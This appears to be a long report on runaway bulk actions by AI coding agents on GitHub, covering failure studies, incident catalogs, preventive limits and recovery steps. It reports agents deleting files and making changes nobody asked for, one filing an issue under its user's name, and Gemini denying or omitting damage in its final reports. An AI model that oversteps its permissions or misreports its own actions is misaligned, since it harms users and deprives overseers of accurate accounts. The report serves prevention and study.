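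Only a few replications clearly involve a code host. Besides the one about published screenshots, the researchers ran two in Codex CLI and Claude Code. One tested whether the agent would push a side effect of a build to `main`, and the other whether it would merge a change despite a failing required check. Neither product did so in three attempts each, but six runs are too few to prove much, as with the screenshots.

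### Naming the hazard

The same researchers then tested what would have stopped the agents. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm in at least two of its three main sessions. They changed one thing at a time and ran each version three to five times. The starting rates of harm were very high because they had chosen cases where the models usually failed.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
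|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| User repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |
| Note states the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| Note states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

The most effective note described both the problem and its consequence. In the Replit replication, the note was a warning that the tests drop the live database. With notes like this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions (2.5%), compared with 58% when the note left out the consequence. A neutral note of the same length had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come from the interruption itself.

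Repeating the rule had little effect, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Qu and colleagues that a short statement of what the user had agreed to prevented most overreach. The results probably differ because such a statement helps an agent that doesn't know its limits. The agent in the Replit replication already knows that it should change nothing, but it doesn't realize that running the tests will change something.

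Showing an agent the relevant fact often isn't enough to prevent harm. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 164 harmful sessions by two of the models. It found that in 64 of them, the agent had seen output revealing the hazard before doing the damage. The agent's text didn't identify the hazard in any of the 164. By the same logic, an agent about to run a loop in the wrong folder might ignore a printed path but heed a note that the loop will open issues in twelve projects.

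A warning can only be given if someone knows about the hazard in advance, as the researchers did because they had built it into the replication. Some models also go ahead despite the warning. In a separate test, the researchers took 49 harmful sessions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and replayed the harmful step with various changes. In 22 of the sessions, the model kept making the same choice even when the warning came immediately before that step.

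### Mistakes in ordinary work

Catalogs of failures leave out everything that went well. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started from tasks instead in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. Their benchmark has 7,400 samples built from 115 real repositories, and they tested each agent on about 1,000 of the samples. The tasks are simple, such as writing a function, deleting a file or moving code between files. The researchers checked for 11 kinds of misbehavior, most of which involve changing or creating something nobody asked for.

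In the file tasks, agents deleted files without being asked in 3.5% to 24% of cases, depending on the product and model. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 12%. In tasks that only required running or testing code, agents made unnecessary changes to their environment, such as installing packages or switching branches, in up to 53% of cases. All the work was local. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

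The results for resource exhaustion are the most relevant to loops. The label covers infinite loops, very large files and repeated commands that make no progress. When GPT-5 wrote code, resource exhaustion occurred in 1% of cases in the agent program smolagents, 5% in OpenHands and 35% in Agno, which often reran files after small edits. The rate for the same model therefore varied greatly with the surrounding program, as Qu and colleagues also found for overreach.

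A language model decided which sessions counted as resource exhaustion. It agreed with human reviewers in 93.5% of a sample of 200. This is limited support for its decisions because, if resource exhaustion is rare, a model that never reported it would also agree with the reviewers most of the time.

Even so, loops look much more common in these tests than in the complaints Al Hasan and Biswas collected. This is probably because few people file a bug report about an agent that ran the same test ten times before finishing its task. They are more likely to report a loop if it costs a lot of money or fills a public tracker.

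*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 20,574 real sessions between developers and agents. Cases where the agent did more than the developer asked make up 10.2% of the total, which is apparently a count of problems rather than sessions. Sometimes the agent treated a question as permission to change code, or a narrow task as a reason to add new infrastructure. Errors in operating the computer, including incorrect paths and checks run against the wrong target, make up only 2.9%. Agents corrected about a fifth of these errors themselves, often because the shell reported the problem immediately.

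In everyday work, agents seem to overreach more often than they act in the wrong place, although wrong targets are far more prominent among the coding incidents that made news. The categories don't match exactly, but the difference makes sense. Developers can undo an unwanted edit when they see it. A wrong path usually produces a harmless error, but serious damage happens when the path exists and the command works.

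Only one of the studies discussed here, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), deals entirely with a code host. It examines 33,000 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. Projects rejected some of them because they were duplicates or added unwanted features. A runaway agent often produces both, but so can many separate users, as happened in the flood at OpenClaw. Researchers studying individual pull requests would have to group them by run to tell which cause was responsible.

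### Why the counts are not rates

The catalogs don't record how many agent runs ended without a runaway, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents cause one. The 547 confirmed failures out of 16,586 issues, about 3.3%, reflect only what people write in issue trackers, and a developer whose agent worked properly has no reason to open an issue.

The growth in incidents is hard to interpret for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. That is about seven times as many per month, while incidents with an attacker rose by only about 40%. But people also used agents much more, and agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub rose sixfold. Agents could therefore have caused more accidents in total even if they became safer per task.

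Publicity affects the counts too. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the 199 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, which probably reflects their popularity and openness more than their safety. Both totals include incidents from the companies' own evaluations. A few prolific publishers strongly influence the registry. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources, the share of records with real harm rose from 24% to 40%. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

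The registry also understates the size of bulk actions, because it treats a campaign as one record however many items it affects. By that rule, the 181 repositories that one agent created at Agentathon would count as much as a single deleted file. The rule is reasonable for a list of events, and if every affected item were counted instead, a few huge runaways would dominate the totals.

The records also contain errors. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incidents they collected, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. For another two, the best source contradicted the story. One was a report that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. Wrong numbers matter much more in a study of runaways than in a study of causes, because the number of changes is the central fact about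 a runaway.

Agents' own accounts of incidents are also unreliable. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the damage in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. A victim who asks the agent what happened and posts the answer may pass on a false explanation, which a catalog may then record.

### Which causes matter most

Wrong targets appear to be the most common cause of accidents damaging enough to make the news. Excluding the 31 coding incidents that involved untrusted instructions or components leaves 36 in the catalog by Wang and colleagues, and 21 of those (58%) were wrong targets.

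Some of these cases may have begun with a misread instruction. The researchers labeled each incident by the cause closest to the agent's final decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as a wrong target even if the request was unclear. Al Hasan and Biswas have no label for wrong targets, and broken instructions rank first on their list. An agent that edits a second repository after being told to stay in the first could be counted as either a wrong target or a broken instruction. The evidence supports treating mistakes about scope and target as the main source of serious accidents, but it can't reliably rank one above the other.

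The role of loops is less certain. They account for few complaints, and the larger catalogs don't list them as a separate cause, but the tests suggest that many go unreported. Loops may also matter more on code hosts than elsewhere because a host can restart an agent whenever something changes, though none of the studies tested this.

GitHub or another code host could come closest to measuring how often runaway bulk actions happen, since it records every change and the account that made it. It could count how often one account makes hundreds of similar changes in an hour and how often someone soon reverses them. The result would still be approximate, because the host has no record of how many changes the person running the agent wanted.

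## Limits that keep one mistake from becoming hundreds

Most of the limits that keep a mistaken run small have to be in place before the agent starts, and each works better against some causes than others. Suppose the maintainers of a project called `acme/app` want an agent to close 4,000 outdated issues. Before the run, they can restrict the agent's token and name the target in every command. They can then ask for a dry run, check a sample of the proposed closures and cap how many issues the agent may close. They can also set a budget and decide who will stop the run if it goes wrong.

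### Where the agent can act

The token comes first because it limits the damage any later mistake can do. GitHub's newer, fine-grained personal tokens work only in the repositories their owner selects and carry only the permissions the owner chooses. For this job, the agent needs to read the code of `acme/app` and write to its issues. If the token allows only that and the agent runs a loop in the wrong folder, its requests to other projects fail.

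Write access to issues lets the agent close, open, relabel and reassign any number of them. A narrow token is therefore a good defense against changes to the wrong repository, but it doesn't prevent mass changes inside `acme/app` if the agent misreads the definition of "out of date" or gets stuck in a loop.

Some tokens have more permissions than their job requires because nobody has revisited an old setting. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made the token it supplies to workflows read-only by default in new organizations but did not change the setting in existing organizations. Teams that ran agents in workflows also used to store a long-lived personal token so the workflow could call Copilot's models. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that the built-in token could make those calls instead.

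On a developer's own computer, an agent can often use every credential the developer has. In October, GitHub (2026) released a local sandbox for Copilot that can restrict which folders the agent's commands read or change, and can block them from using the credentials stored for Git and `gh`. A company can make the sandbox compulsory. If the developer with twelve repositories in `/work` had confined the agent to `/work/website`, the misplaced loop could not have entered the other eleven.

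Every command should also name its target repository, `acme/app`, for example with the `-R` option. This keeps a command run in the wrong folder from acting on another repository that a broad token can reach. It doesn't prevent a wrong repository name or the more common mistake, a wrong list of issues in the right repository.

### What a dry run can show

A dry run of the 4,000 closures should list each issue's number, title and reason for closing, with totals for each reason and repository. Maintainers can often spot a mistake from the totals alone. If they expected 4,000 closures and the list has 9,000, the agent has probably misunderstood the rule. A second repository in the totals suggests that some closures target the wrong repository. The agent should see the totals too, because Wang and colleagues found that a note stating a hazard and its consequence prevented much of the harm in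 their tests.

A language model may choose different issues to close the second time, so a fresh run after a dry run can act on a list that nobody has checked. It is safer to save the approved list and have an ordinary script close exactly those issues, after confirming that nobody has commented on them since.

Dry runs are poor at revealing self-triggering loops, because these loops need real changes to set off the next run and a dry run makes none. In the Gemini CLI case, a dry run of either workflow would have listed one sensible label change.

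### How large a sample is enough

Nobody wants to read 4,000 entries, so the maintainers pick 60 at random, check them carefully and find no errors. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If 5% of the closures were wrong, or 200 issues, each random pick would have a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 60 were right would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

That is about one in 22. At the usual 95% confidence level, the maintainers can conclude only that there were probably fewer than about 200 wrong closures. The true number could well be zero, but the sample can't establish that. A common shortcut gives almost the same answer. After *n* checks that find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 checks.

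To rule out a smaller number of wrong closures, the maintainers need a larger sample with no wrong closures in it. Each sample size below gives a 95% chance of finding at least one if the batch contains the number shown. The sizes are calculated for a batch of 4,000 issues.

| Wrong closures among 4,000 | Error rate | Random closures to check |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 58 |
| 80 | 2% | 146 |
| 40 | 1% | 288 |
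| 20 | 0.5% | 556 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 2,108 |

If each check takes three minutes, a sample of 60 takes three hours, one of 288 takes more than 14 hours, and one of 2,108 takes over 100. These samples are also large enough only if no check finds an error. With a single error in 288, as many as about 65 closures could be wrong. The maintainers should then find out why the agent made that mistake and search the whole list for other closures with the same cause.

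A random sample can also miss a rule that the agent seldom uses. Suppose the agent closes 100 of the 4,000 issues on the grounds that they belong in a plugin, and all 100 closures are wrong. A random sample of 60 has about a 22% chance of including none of them. Checking ten closures for each closing reason would expose the mistake.

Working in batches reduces the damage when a sample misses errors. The maintainers could divide the list at random into ten batches of 400, check 60 closures in each batch and close the batch only if all 60 are right. With a 5% error rate, the first batch would have less than a 4% chance of passing, and passing it would let through only 20 wrong closures. The first two batches would both pass about one time in 800. With a single check of 60 for the whole list, a sample that missed the errors would let through all 200. If nothing is wrong, the ten checks take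 30 hours instead of three, but they cover 600 closures, enough to rule out an error rate of 0.5%.

Maintainers with no time to check anything need a much lower cap. A misread rule can make every closure wrong, so if they could cope with 20 wrong closures, the agent should make no more than 20 before someone looks at the results.

### Caps and GitHub's own ceiling

A cap on changes works whatever the cause of the mistake, provided it counts the right thing. A cap of 25 closures per run would limit the damage from a misread rule, a faulty list or a retry that goes on too long within one session. It would not stop a chain of runs that each make one change, as in the Gemini CLI loop. With one run a day, closing the 4,000 issues would take 160 days, so someone will be tempted to run the agent every hour. It could then close 600 issues a day without exceeding the cap on each run. A second cap,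 on the daily total, would prevent this.

If nobody sets a cap, the only ceiling is the host's rate limit. Under GitHub's general limits of 80 new items a minute and 500 an hour, an agent that opened issues from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. could create:

9 hours × 500 issues an hour = 4,500 issues

An agent posting new content 80 times a minute would reach the hourly limit in just over six minutes, then have to wait for the rest of the hour. Using the workflow's built-in token would not reduce how much it could post, because that token's general limit of 1,000 requests an hour is higher than the limit for new content. The actual maximum may be lower, since GitHub doesn't publish every limit and can change them without notice.

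Closing issues may go much faster. GitHub also limits REST requests to 900 points a minute, and most requests that change something use five points, which allows 180 of them a minute. If closing an issue doesn't count as creating content, an agent with a personal token could close all 4,000 in about 22 minutes and stay under the hourly limit of 5,000 requests. If it also posted a comment on each issue, the job would take about eight hours because of the limit of 500 an hour.

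### Budgets and the person in charge

A time or money budget stops an agent that keeps working without making progress. It is a poor substitute for a cap on changes, because cost depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a labeling agent that took 28 turns and ten minutes to label two issues. By contrast, a single command looped through and deleted Gaubert's 29 worktrees.

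A per-run budget also fails to catch cheap runs that repeat. The CleverAgents dispatcher spent about 18 cents each time it picked up the same pull request, so a limit of $10 per run would never have stopped it, though a daily budget for the whole project eventually would have. Neither budget would affect a loop of scripts that makes no model calls.

A time limit is more useful if the agent has to pause between changes. ClawSweeper, for example, pauses for five seconds before each closure. With that pause, an agent that closes issues one at a time can close at most 720 in an hour, so a one-hour limit acts as a rough cap even if the agent misjudges every issue.

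The pause also gives a person time to step in. Before the run starts, someone should know that stopping it is their job and have the permissions to do so. In principle, this person can stop a mistake with any cause, including one that nobody foresaw. In the Effect audit, a person ended the run with one message. This limit fails when the mistake takes only thirty seconds. It also fails when the person is asleep, so a large run should start in the morning.

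Larger companies can assign part of this responsibility through GitHub. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) announced a role for administrators who manage AI features and a log of what agents do. But an administrator who oversees hundreds of agents is unlikely to be watching any particular run, so each large run still needs someone responsible for it.

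### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates requests from changes

GitHub has built several of these limits into GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that it left public preview on 28 October 2026. A developer writes the agent's instructions in plain English, with a block of settings at the top of the file, and the tool turns the file into an ordinary workflow. The settings for the `acme/app` job might look like this:

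```
on: workflow_dispatch
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  staged: true
  close-issue:
    target: "*"
    required-labels: [stale-candidate]
    max: 25
```

The first line means that someone starts the workflow by hand. The `safe-outputs` block lists the changes the agent may request. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the design, which treats the agent as untrusted, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives the current settings. A run goes through four stages:

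1. The agent starts in its own job, inside a container and behind a firewall. Its access to GitHub is read-only, so it can read the issues but can't close one.
2. When the agent decides to close an issue, it calls a tool that adds the request to a queue. The tool's reply confirms that it has recorded the request, and nothing on GitHub changes yet.
3. After the agent exits, fixed checks that involve no language model filter the queue. They remove kinds of change that the settings don't allow, enforce the maximum and clean up the text. A separate job also scans the proposed changes for threats.
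4. Another job, which has permission to write to issues, closes those that remain. It rejects any issue without the label `stale-candidate`.

Actions are counted outside the agent's job, so the agent can't raise the limit by misreading its instructions. If it asks to close all 4,000 issues, at most 25 can be closed.

The line `staged: true` makes the run a dry run, in which the last job writes a preview and changes nothing. GitHub's *Staged Mode* recommends triggering the workflow on a real event, reviewing the preview, adjusting the instructions and repeating until the output looks right. Turning staged mode off starts a new run in which the agent decides again, so reviewing the preview tests the instructions but doesn't approve a particular list of actions.

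The default maximums are low for most kinds of change.

| Requested change | Default maximum per run |
|---|---|
| Open an issue | 1 |
| Close an issue | 1 |
| Post a comment | 1 |
| Assign a user to an issue | 1 |
| Open a pull request | 1 |
| Remove labels | 3 |
| Add labels | 5 calls, each with up to 10 labels |
| Close a pull request without merging it | 10 |
| Report a code-scanning alert | No limit |

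By default, closures and comments also apply only to the item that started the run, unless the settings name another item or allow any item, as `target: "*"` does in the example. GitHub's list of built-in outputs doesn't include creating a repository or deleting a branch, so an agent confined to that list could not have published screenshots in a new public repository or deleted remote branches during a clean-up.

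The tool also limits spending, by default to 1,000 AI credits per run, or $10 at $0.01 per credit. GitHub says its usage figures are estimates and may differ from the final bill. A separate daily limit can prevent new runs from starting.

The maximums apply to each run, so frequent runs can still produce many changes. Even a workflow with no `safe-outputs` block can open one issue per run, or 24 a day if it runs every hour. An agent can cause even more changes if its settings let it start other workflows. The documentation gives the default maximum number of workflows it can start as three in one place and one in another, and a developer can raise it to 50. If each of those 50 workflows could open five issues, one run could lead to 250 issues.

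Some options weaken the protection against loops or duplicates. GitHub suggests using a GitHub App's token for the write job because it is short-lived and has narrow permissions, but a workflow that uses one loses the built-in token's protection against loops. An administrator or maintainer can also replay the queued requests from a run whose write job failed. If that job opened some issues before it failed, a replay could open them again unless the workflow checks for duplicate titles.

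The largest gap is that developers can bypass the queue. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. An agent whose own job has direct write permission can change issues without passing the checks. GitHub's March 2026 documentation described such permissions as blocked by default, so a developer would have to enable them deliberately.

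It is easier to lose the limits by accident with a custom job. A team that wants its agent to delete old branches can't use a built-in output, so it might write a script that deletes every branch on the agent's list. The job is separate from the agent, so it looks as safe as the built-in ones. But if the list contains 300 branches, the script will delete all 300 unless its author has added a maximum.

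A required reviewer can cover some of this gap. Developers can attach the write job to a protected environment, a GitHub feature that holds a job until a named person approves it or a waiting period ends. The setting works for custom jobs as well as built-in ones. The reviewer still needs to see the list of changes, since they can't tell from a job name like "clean up branches" how many branches it will delete.

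### Confidence is a poor filter for repeated mistakes

In July 2026, GitHub previewed three controls for agents that change issues. With approvals, an agent can suggest a change, which waits on the issue until someone accepts or declines it. With confidence levels, the agent rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low. GitHub applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the rest for review, though a repository's administrators can move the threshold. The third control records the agent's reason for each change. At launch, the controls covered labels, types, fields, assignees and closures.

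Approvals are optional for the agent. GitHub describes them as "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly. They work well when an agent follows its instructions, but they can't stop an agent that has misunderstood those instructions.

Relying on confidence has a different weakness, because an agent's confidence may reflect how clearly an issue fits the rule it is using, even if it has misread that rule. For example, an agent that believes a merged upstream fix settles a Fedora bug has no reason to doubt any closure where it finds such a fix. It could rate hundreds of wrong closures as high confidence, and GitHub would apply them all while the maintainers spent their time on the cases the agent had marked as uncertain.

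Even scattered errors can add up when high-confidence closures skip review. If the agent rated 3,600 of the 4,000 closures as high confidence and was right about 97% of them, it would wrongly close 108 issues without review. The maintainers still need to sample the high-confidence group, because they can't estimate its error rate any other way.

The recorded reasons are probably more useful for catching a bulk mistake than a single one. A maintainer who knows Fedora's rules might overlook one odd closure but would notice the same wrong reason on 200 of them. The reasons can still mislead because the agent writes them itself, so a reviewer should open a few issues and check that each reason matches what happened.

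### What the limits cost

Every limit slows correct runs as well as mistaken ones. If a maintainer spent three minutes approving each of the 4,000 closures, the approvals would take 200 hours, and the project might reasonably decide to leave its old issues open. At ten seconds each, the approvals would take about 11 hours, but the maintainer could do little more than read each title.

People also stop reading approval requests when an agent has been reliable for a while, as Gaubert did, and the requests give little protection if people always approve them.

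Fewer and larger approvals make better use of a reviewer's attention. A reviewer can judge a single request that shows 400 proposed closures, their totals by reason and a checked sample, but is likely to click through 400 separate requests without much thought. For changes that are easy to reverse, a small enough cap can replace approval altogether. Next.js, for example, allows its agents 25 closures a week without approval. GitHub similarly limits jsweep, an agent that tidies its code, to one file a day, which spares reviewers a huge pull request that they might approve without reading.

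## Noticing, stopping and undoing a runaway

Most changes an agent makes on a code host can be undone, so a runaway that someone notices early may do little lasting harm. Deleted issues, leaked files and sent emails are the main exceptions. A hasty cleanup can destroy evidence, delete genuine work or trigger the same workflows again.

### Signs of a runaway

The first sign of a runaway is often a full inbox. In *Bulk deleting spam GitHub Issues*, christian (2026) describes waking up to almost 300 emails about issues in a public repository. christian blames a spammer, but a runaway agent that opened issues would look the same in the inbox.

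Some changes don't cause a burst of notifications. According to GitHub's *Deleting an issue*, collaborators aren't notified when someone deletes an issue, so an agent that deleted 300 would attract less attention than one that opened 300. Mentions of people in commit messages also stopped triggering notifications in December 2025, according to GitHub's (2026) list of new features for maintainers.

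The items themselves can also reveal a runaway. People rarely write hundreds of issues with nearly the same title, or make a change exactly every ten minutes. Regular spacing usually means a timer is involved, though it doesn't show which program the timer belongs to.

A used-up test quota, as in the Effect audit, is another sign of a runaway. The operator's own records are less dependable. Agentathon's dashboard looked normal while extra repositories piled up on GitHub, so operators should compare the number of new items on the host with the number the agent was supposed to create.

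Changes that show these signs may still be intended. Asking the person who started the agent may avoid interrupting a planned migration. If that person doesn't answer within a few minutes, pausing the agent by mistake usually does less harm than letting a runaway continue.

### What to do, and in what order

1. **Stop the agent and anything that can restart it.** This includes schedules, dispatchers and queued jobs. Otherwise the next run may add more changes or undo the repairs.
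2. **Revoke its token.** This also blocks any copies of the agent that everyone has forgotten. If the agent pushes code with an SSH key, which is a separate credential, that key needs revoking too.
3. **Disable workflows that react to the changes.** Cancel their waiting runs as well, since the repairs will create events of their own.
4. **Save the logs.** Copy the agent's transcript, the commands it ran and the output of its workflow runs before a temporary machine shuts down or someone deletes the session.
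5. **List every change.** For each item, record what the agent changed, when it did so and what the item looked like before.
6. **Reverse the changes.** Start with a handful, check the result, and then continue in batches.

Responders can revoke the token first if they can't find the running process. Any other program that shares the token will also stop working, which is a good reason to give each agent its own.

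Repairs are best left until the runaway has been stopped and its changes listed, even though the damage is what everyone can see. In the Gemini CLI case, a script that removed the unwanted labels under the bot's name would have triggered the workflow that put them back. Early repairs also make the list of changes harder to compile, because the tracker then mixes the agent's edits with people's corrections.

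GitHub's activity view shows much of what an agent did to a repository's code. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* explains how to filter pushes, merges, forced pushes and branch deletions by user and time. The view does not cover closed issues or changed labels, so finding those takes a separate search of the issue tracker. Each issue's timeline shows which labels were added or removed, so a script can work out the old labels and restore them. The script should skip any issue that a person has edited since the agent changed it.

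### Why closing the chat window may not be enough

A cloud agent runs on its provider's computers, so it can continue after its user closes the browser or switches off the laptop. To stop it, the user has to cancel the task in the provider's list of sessions. An agent inside a GitHub workflow runs on a machine assigned to that job, so someone has to cancel the workflow run.

Even an agent on the user's own computer may leave behind a background process or a scheduled job that outlasts the conversation. Stopping the process doesn't remove a scheduled job that will start another one. Someone should check the system's scheduler, the running processes and the repository's scheduled workflows, then watch for at least one full scheduling interval to confirm that nothing new appears.

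### What can be undone

The table lists the usual options on GitHub. The triage role lets someone manage issues and pull requests but not change the code.

| Action | How to undo it | Who can do it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue closed | Reopen it | The person who closed it, or anyone with the triage role or higher | No stated limit |
| Issue deleted | No way back | Nobody | Permanent immediately |
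| Label changed on an issue | Change it back | Triage role or higher | No stated limit |
| Pull request opened | Close it, or archive it to hide it | Its author or the triage role can close it; administrators can archive it | No stated limit |
| Pull request merged | Merge a new pull request that reverses it | Write access | No stated limit, but later work may conflict |
| Branch deleted | Restore it from its closed pull request, or push it again from a local copy | Write access | No confirmed limit on GitHub; local records usually last at least 30 days |
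| History overwritten by a forced push | Find the old commit and push it back | Read access to look; write access to push | Local records usually last at least 30 days |
| Repository deleted | Restore it in the settings | The personal account or an organization owner | 90 days, with an exception for forks |
| Private content published | Remove it, without recovering copies | People with control of the repository | Too late once someone has copied it |
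| Emails sent | No way back | Nobody | Permanent immediately |

Reopening issues is simple for maintainers but not for the people who reported the bugs. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, people can reopen issues they closed themselves. In an older version of the same table, GitHub's *Permission levels for repositories owned by an organization*, only people with the triage role or above can close and reopen everyone else's issues. If an agent closes 300 reports under a maintainer's account, the people who wrote them have to ask for help reopening them, as they did at Next.js.

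In July 2026, GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could now hide unwanted pull requests in bulk. An archived pull request is closed and locked, and anyone who isn't an administrator gets a "not found" page. GitHub's *Archive pull requests* says that unarchiving a pull request makes it visible again but leaves it closed and locked, so an administrator who archived a genuine proposal by mistake has to reopen and unlock it separately.

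GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains that reverting a merged pull request creates a new one that undoes its changes, which someone then has to merge. The original merge stays in the history. If later work has changed the same lines, a developer may need to revert the individual commits by hand. After a runaway that merged 100 pull requests, one combined revert may be easier to test than 100 separate ones.

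Deleted branches are often recoverable. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* describes a "Restore branch" button on closed pull requests. The page gives no deadline for using it. The only evidence that the button works indefinitely is a 2013 helpdesk reply, which a user quotes second-hand in *Is there an expiry time on restoring a deleted branch*. A branch that never had a pull request has no such button, so the project needs a copy of its commits to restore it.

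Those commits may survive in someone's local repository. Git keeps a log, called the reflog, of the commits that a local copy has had checked out. Git's guide to data recovery gives an example in which a hard reset drops two commits from a branch. The developer runs `git reflog`, finds the last good commit, `ab1afef`, and attaches a new branch to it:

```
git reflog
git branch recover-branch ab1afef
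```

The new branch brings back both commits, because each commit links to the one before it. If the reflog is missing too, `git fsck --full` can list commits that no branch uses.

This kind of recovery has a time limit. Hamano writes in *git reflog* that Git keeps ordinary entries for 90 days by default, but only 30 if the current branch no longer leads to the commit. Once nothing refers to a commit, Git's cleanup command can remove it after two weeks by default, according to Git's documentation. Developers should therefore avoid cleaning up their local copies after a runaway. A colleague's copy may also have a record of where a deleted remote branch pointed, unless that colleague has told Git to discard such records. None of these methods recovers uncommitted changes.

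A forced push replaces a branch's history on the remote, but the replaced version may still be visible. GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023) describes a view that lets anyone with read access find a forced push and compare the code before and after it. Before this view existed, people had to ask GitHub support for a record of pushes.

The same feature makes a leaked password harder to remove. Deleting the file that contains it in a new commit leaves the password in the history, which everyone who clones the repository downloads. Rewriting the history changes every later commit, so all contributors have to move their work onto the new version. A developer quoted by DevClass worried that the activity view could still show what a forced push had replaced. After a leak, it is safer to change the password first and clean up the repository later.

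Restoring a whole repository is easier than recovering one deleted issue. GitHub allows a deleted repository to be restored within 90 days, according to its page *Restoring a deleted repository*, although the repository may take an hour to appear in the list of deleted repositories and comes back without its team permissions. An earlier version of the page also warned that restored issues would have no labels. HM could therefore probably have recovered any valid Agentathon entries that his cleanup script deleted.

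The exception for forks matters most to popular projects. If other people's forks still exist, the owner can't use the restore button and has to contact GitHub support. An agent that deleted 20 private experiments might cause less trouble than one that deleted a single well-known library.

GitHub can hide notifications on its own site but can't recall emails it has already sent. It says it cleared nearly 6 million "ghost" notifications left by spam in December 2025. Before fixes like this, users could have unread alerts that they couldn't clear on the website. *Deleting GitHub notifications* shows how to remove them through the API.

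### Cleaning up almost 300 issues

GitHub's website lets an administrator delete issues one at a time, which would have been tedious for christian's 300. The post gives a faster method using `gh`. christian installed `gh`, created a fine-grained token that could read and write issues, and logged in from a local copy of the repository. The next command printed the number of every open issue:

```
gh issue list --state open --limit 1000 --json number -q '.[].number'
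```

Without the `--limit` option, `gh` would have listed only 30 issues. Then christian passed each issue number to `gh issue delete`, with `--yes` to skip the confirmation.

The account behind the token must also be allowed to delete issues. In a repository owned by a personal account, only that account can delete them. In an organization, only an administrator or owner can, and GitHub's *Allowing people to delete issues in your organization* says deletion is off until an owner enables it. A workflow's built-in token can't delete issues. In *Viewer not authorized to delete even when using GITHUB_TOKEN?*, users traced a failed attempt to the token's lack of administrator permission.

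The method has two serious risks. The first, which christian warns about, is that the command deletes every open issue, spam or not. A project with 12 genuine reports among 312 open issues would lose those 12 for good.

The other risk arises when christian uses `gh auth refresh` to add the `delete_repo` permission, which allows the deletion of whole repositories. Fine-grained tokens don't use this type of permission, so the browser login in effect replaces the narrow token with a broader one. A mistake in a later script could then do far more damage than the spam. Jumping Rivers, a data science consultancy, points out that deleting repositories by script also skips the website's request to type the repository's name. Anyone who adds the permission should remove it as soon as the job is done.

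A cleanup is itself a bulk action, so it needs the same checks as the agent's original job. Closing unwanted issues is safer than deleting them. Kedasha's *How I Bulk Closed 1000+ GitHub Issues with GitHub Actions* describes doing this at GitHub after someone filled a private repository with more than 1,000 issues titled "undefined". Deleting every open issue would also have destroyed genuine requests from maintainers who were waiting for approval.

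For a flood in `acme/app`, a more careful cleanup could look like this, with the account name and dates changed to fit:

```
gh issue list -R acme/app --state open --author flood-account \
  --search "created:2026-04-02..2026-04-03" --limit 1000 \
  --json number,title,createdAt > flood.json

jq length flood.json

jq -r '.[].number' flood.json |
  xargs -I {} gh issue close {} -R acme/app --reason "not planned"
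```

The first command saves a list of issues that one account opened on the two days of the flood. The second counts them with `jq`, a small program that reads such lists. If the count roughly matches the number of emails, a maintainer should sort the list by title and read it. Reading three hundred near-identical titles takes a few minutes, and a genuine report will stand out. The maintainer should run the last command, which closes exactly the issues on the saved list, only after this check. Adding `head -n 3 |` before `xargs` limits the first attempt to three issues.

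If the agent used a maintainer's own account, filtering by author will also pick up that maintainer's genuine issues, so the titles and times matter more. Closing the issues may send followers almost 300 more notifications, but a wrongly closed issue can be reopened. SpecterOps, a security company, warns that deleting issues can destroy audit trails. Maintainers can still delete individual issues that contain private data once they have saved whatever the investigation needs.

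### Whose name is on the change

Finding the cause is harder when an agent acts under its owner's name. Balić describes one such case in *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*. He left Codex running overnight in a virtual machine to fix a program for a small electronic device. The program kept stalling in Wokwi, an emulator for such devices. When the agent ran out of fixes to try, it used his GitHub login to report the problem in Wokwi's tracker.

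The report was good, with steps to reproduce the problem and logs from both the failing program and a working one. Nothing in it indicated that an agent had written it. Wokwi's maintainer replied as he would to anyone, asking whether Balić had figured it out, and Balić had to explain that he had never approved the report. One useful issue is not a runaway, but 200 issues filed the same way would also have looked like Balić's own work.

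Code has the same problem, because Git takes each commit's author and committer from the settings on the computer where the commit is made. In *The Attribution Problem*, kody-w (2026) found that GitHub credited him with 338 lines of code that Claude Code had written, because the agent had inherited his name and email address. GitHub's activity view is more reliable because it shows which account logged in to push the commits, but it can't show whether a person or an agent was using that account.

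Some agents do leave a clear trace. *The Invisible Agent Problem* (2026), which summarizes a census of 180 million repositories, distinguishes agents that commit through one registered bot account from those that leave a signature in the commit message. It reports 100% precision for detection by bot account, meaning that every commit flagged this way came from the agent. Precision doesn't measure how many agent commits the method misses, and it could easily miss those made by an agent with no account of its own, like kody-w's.

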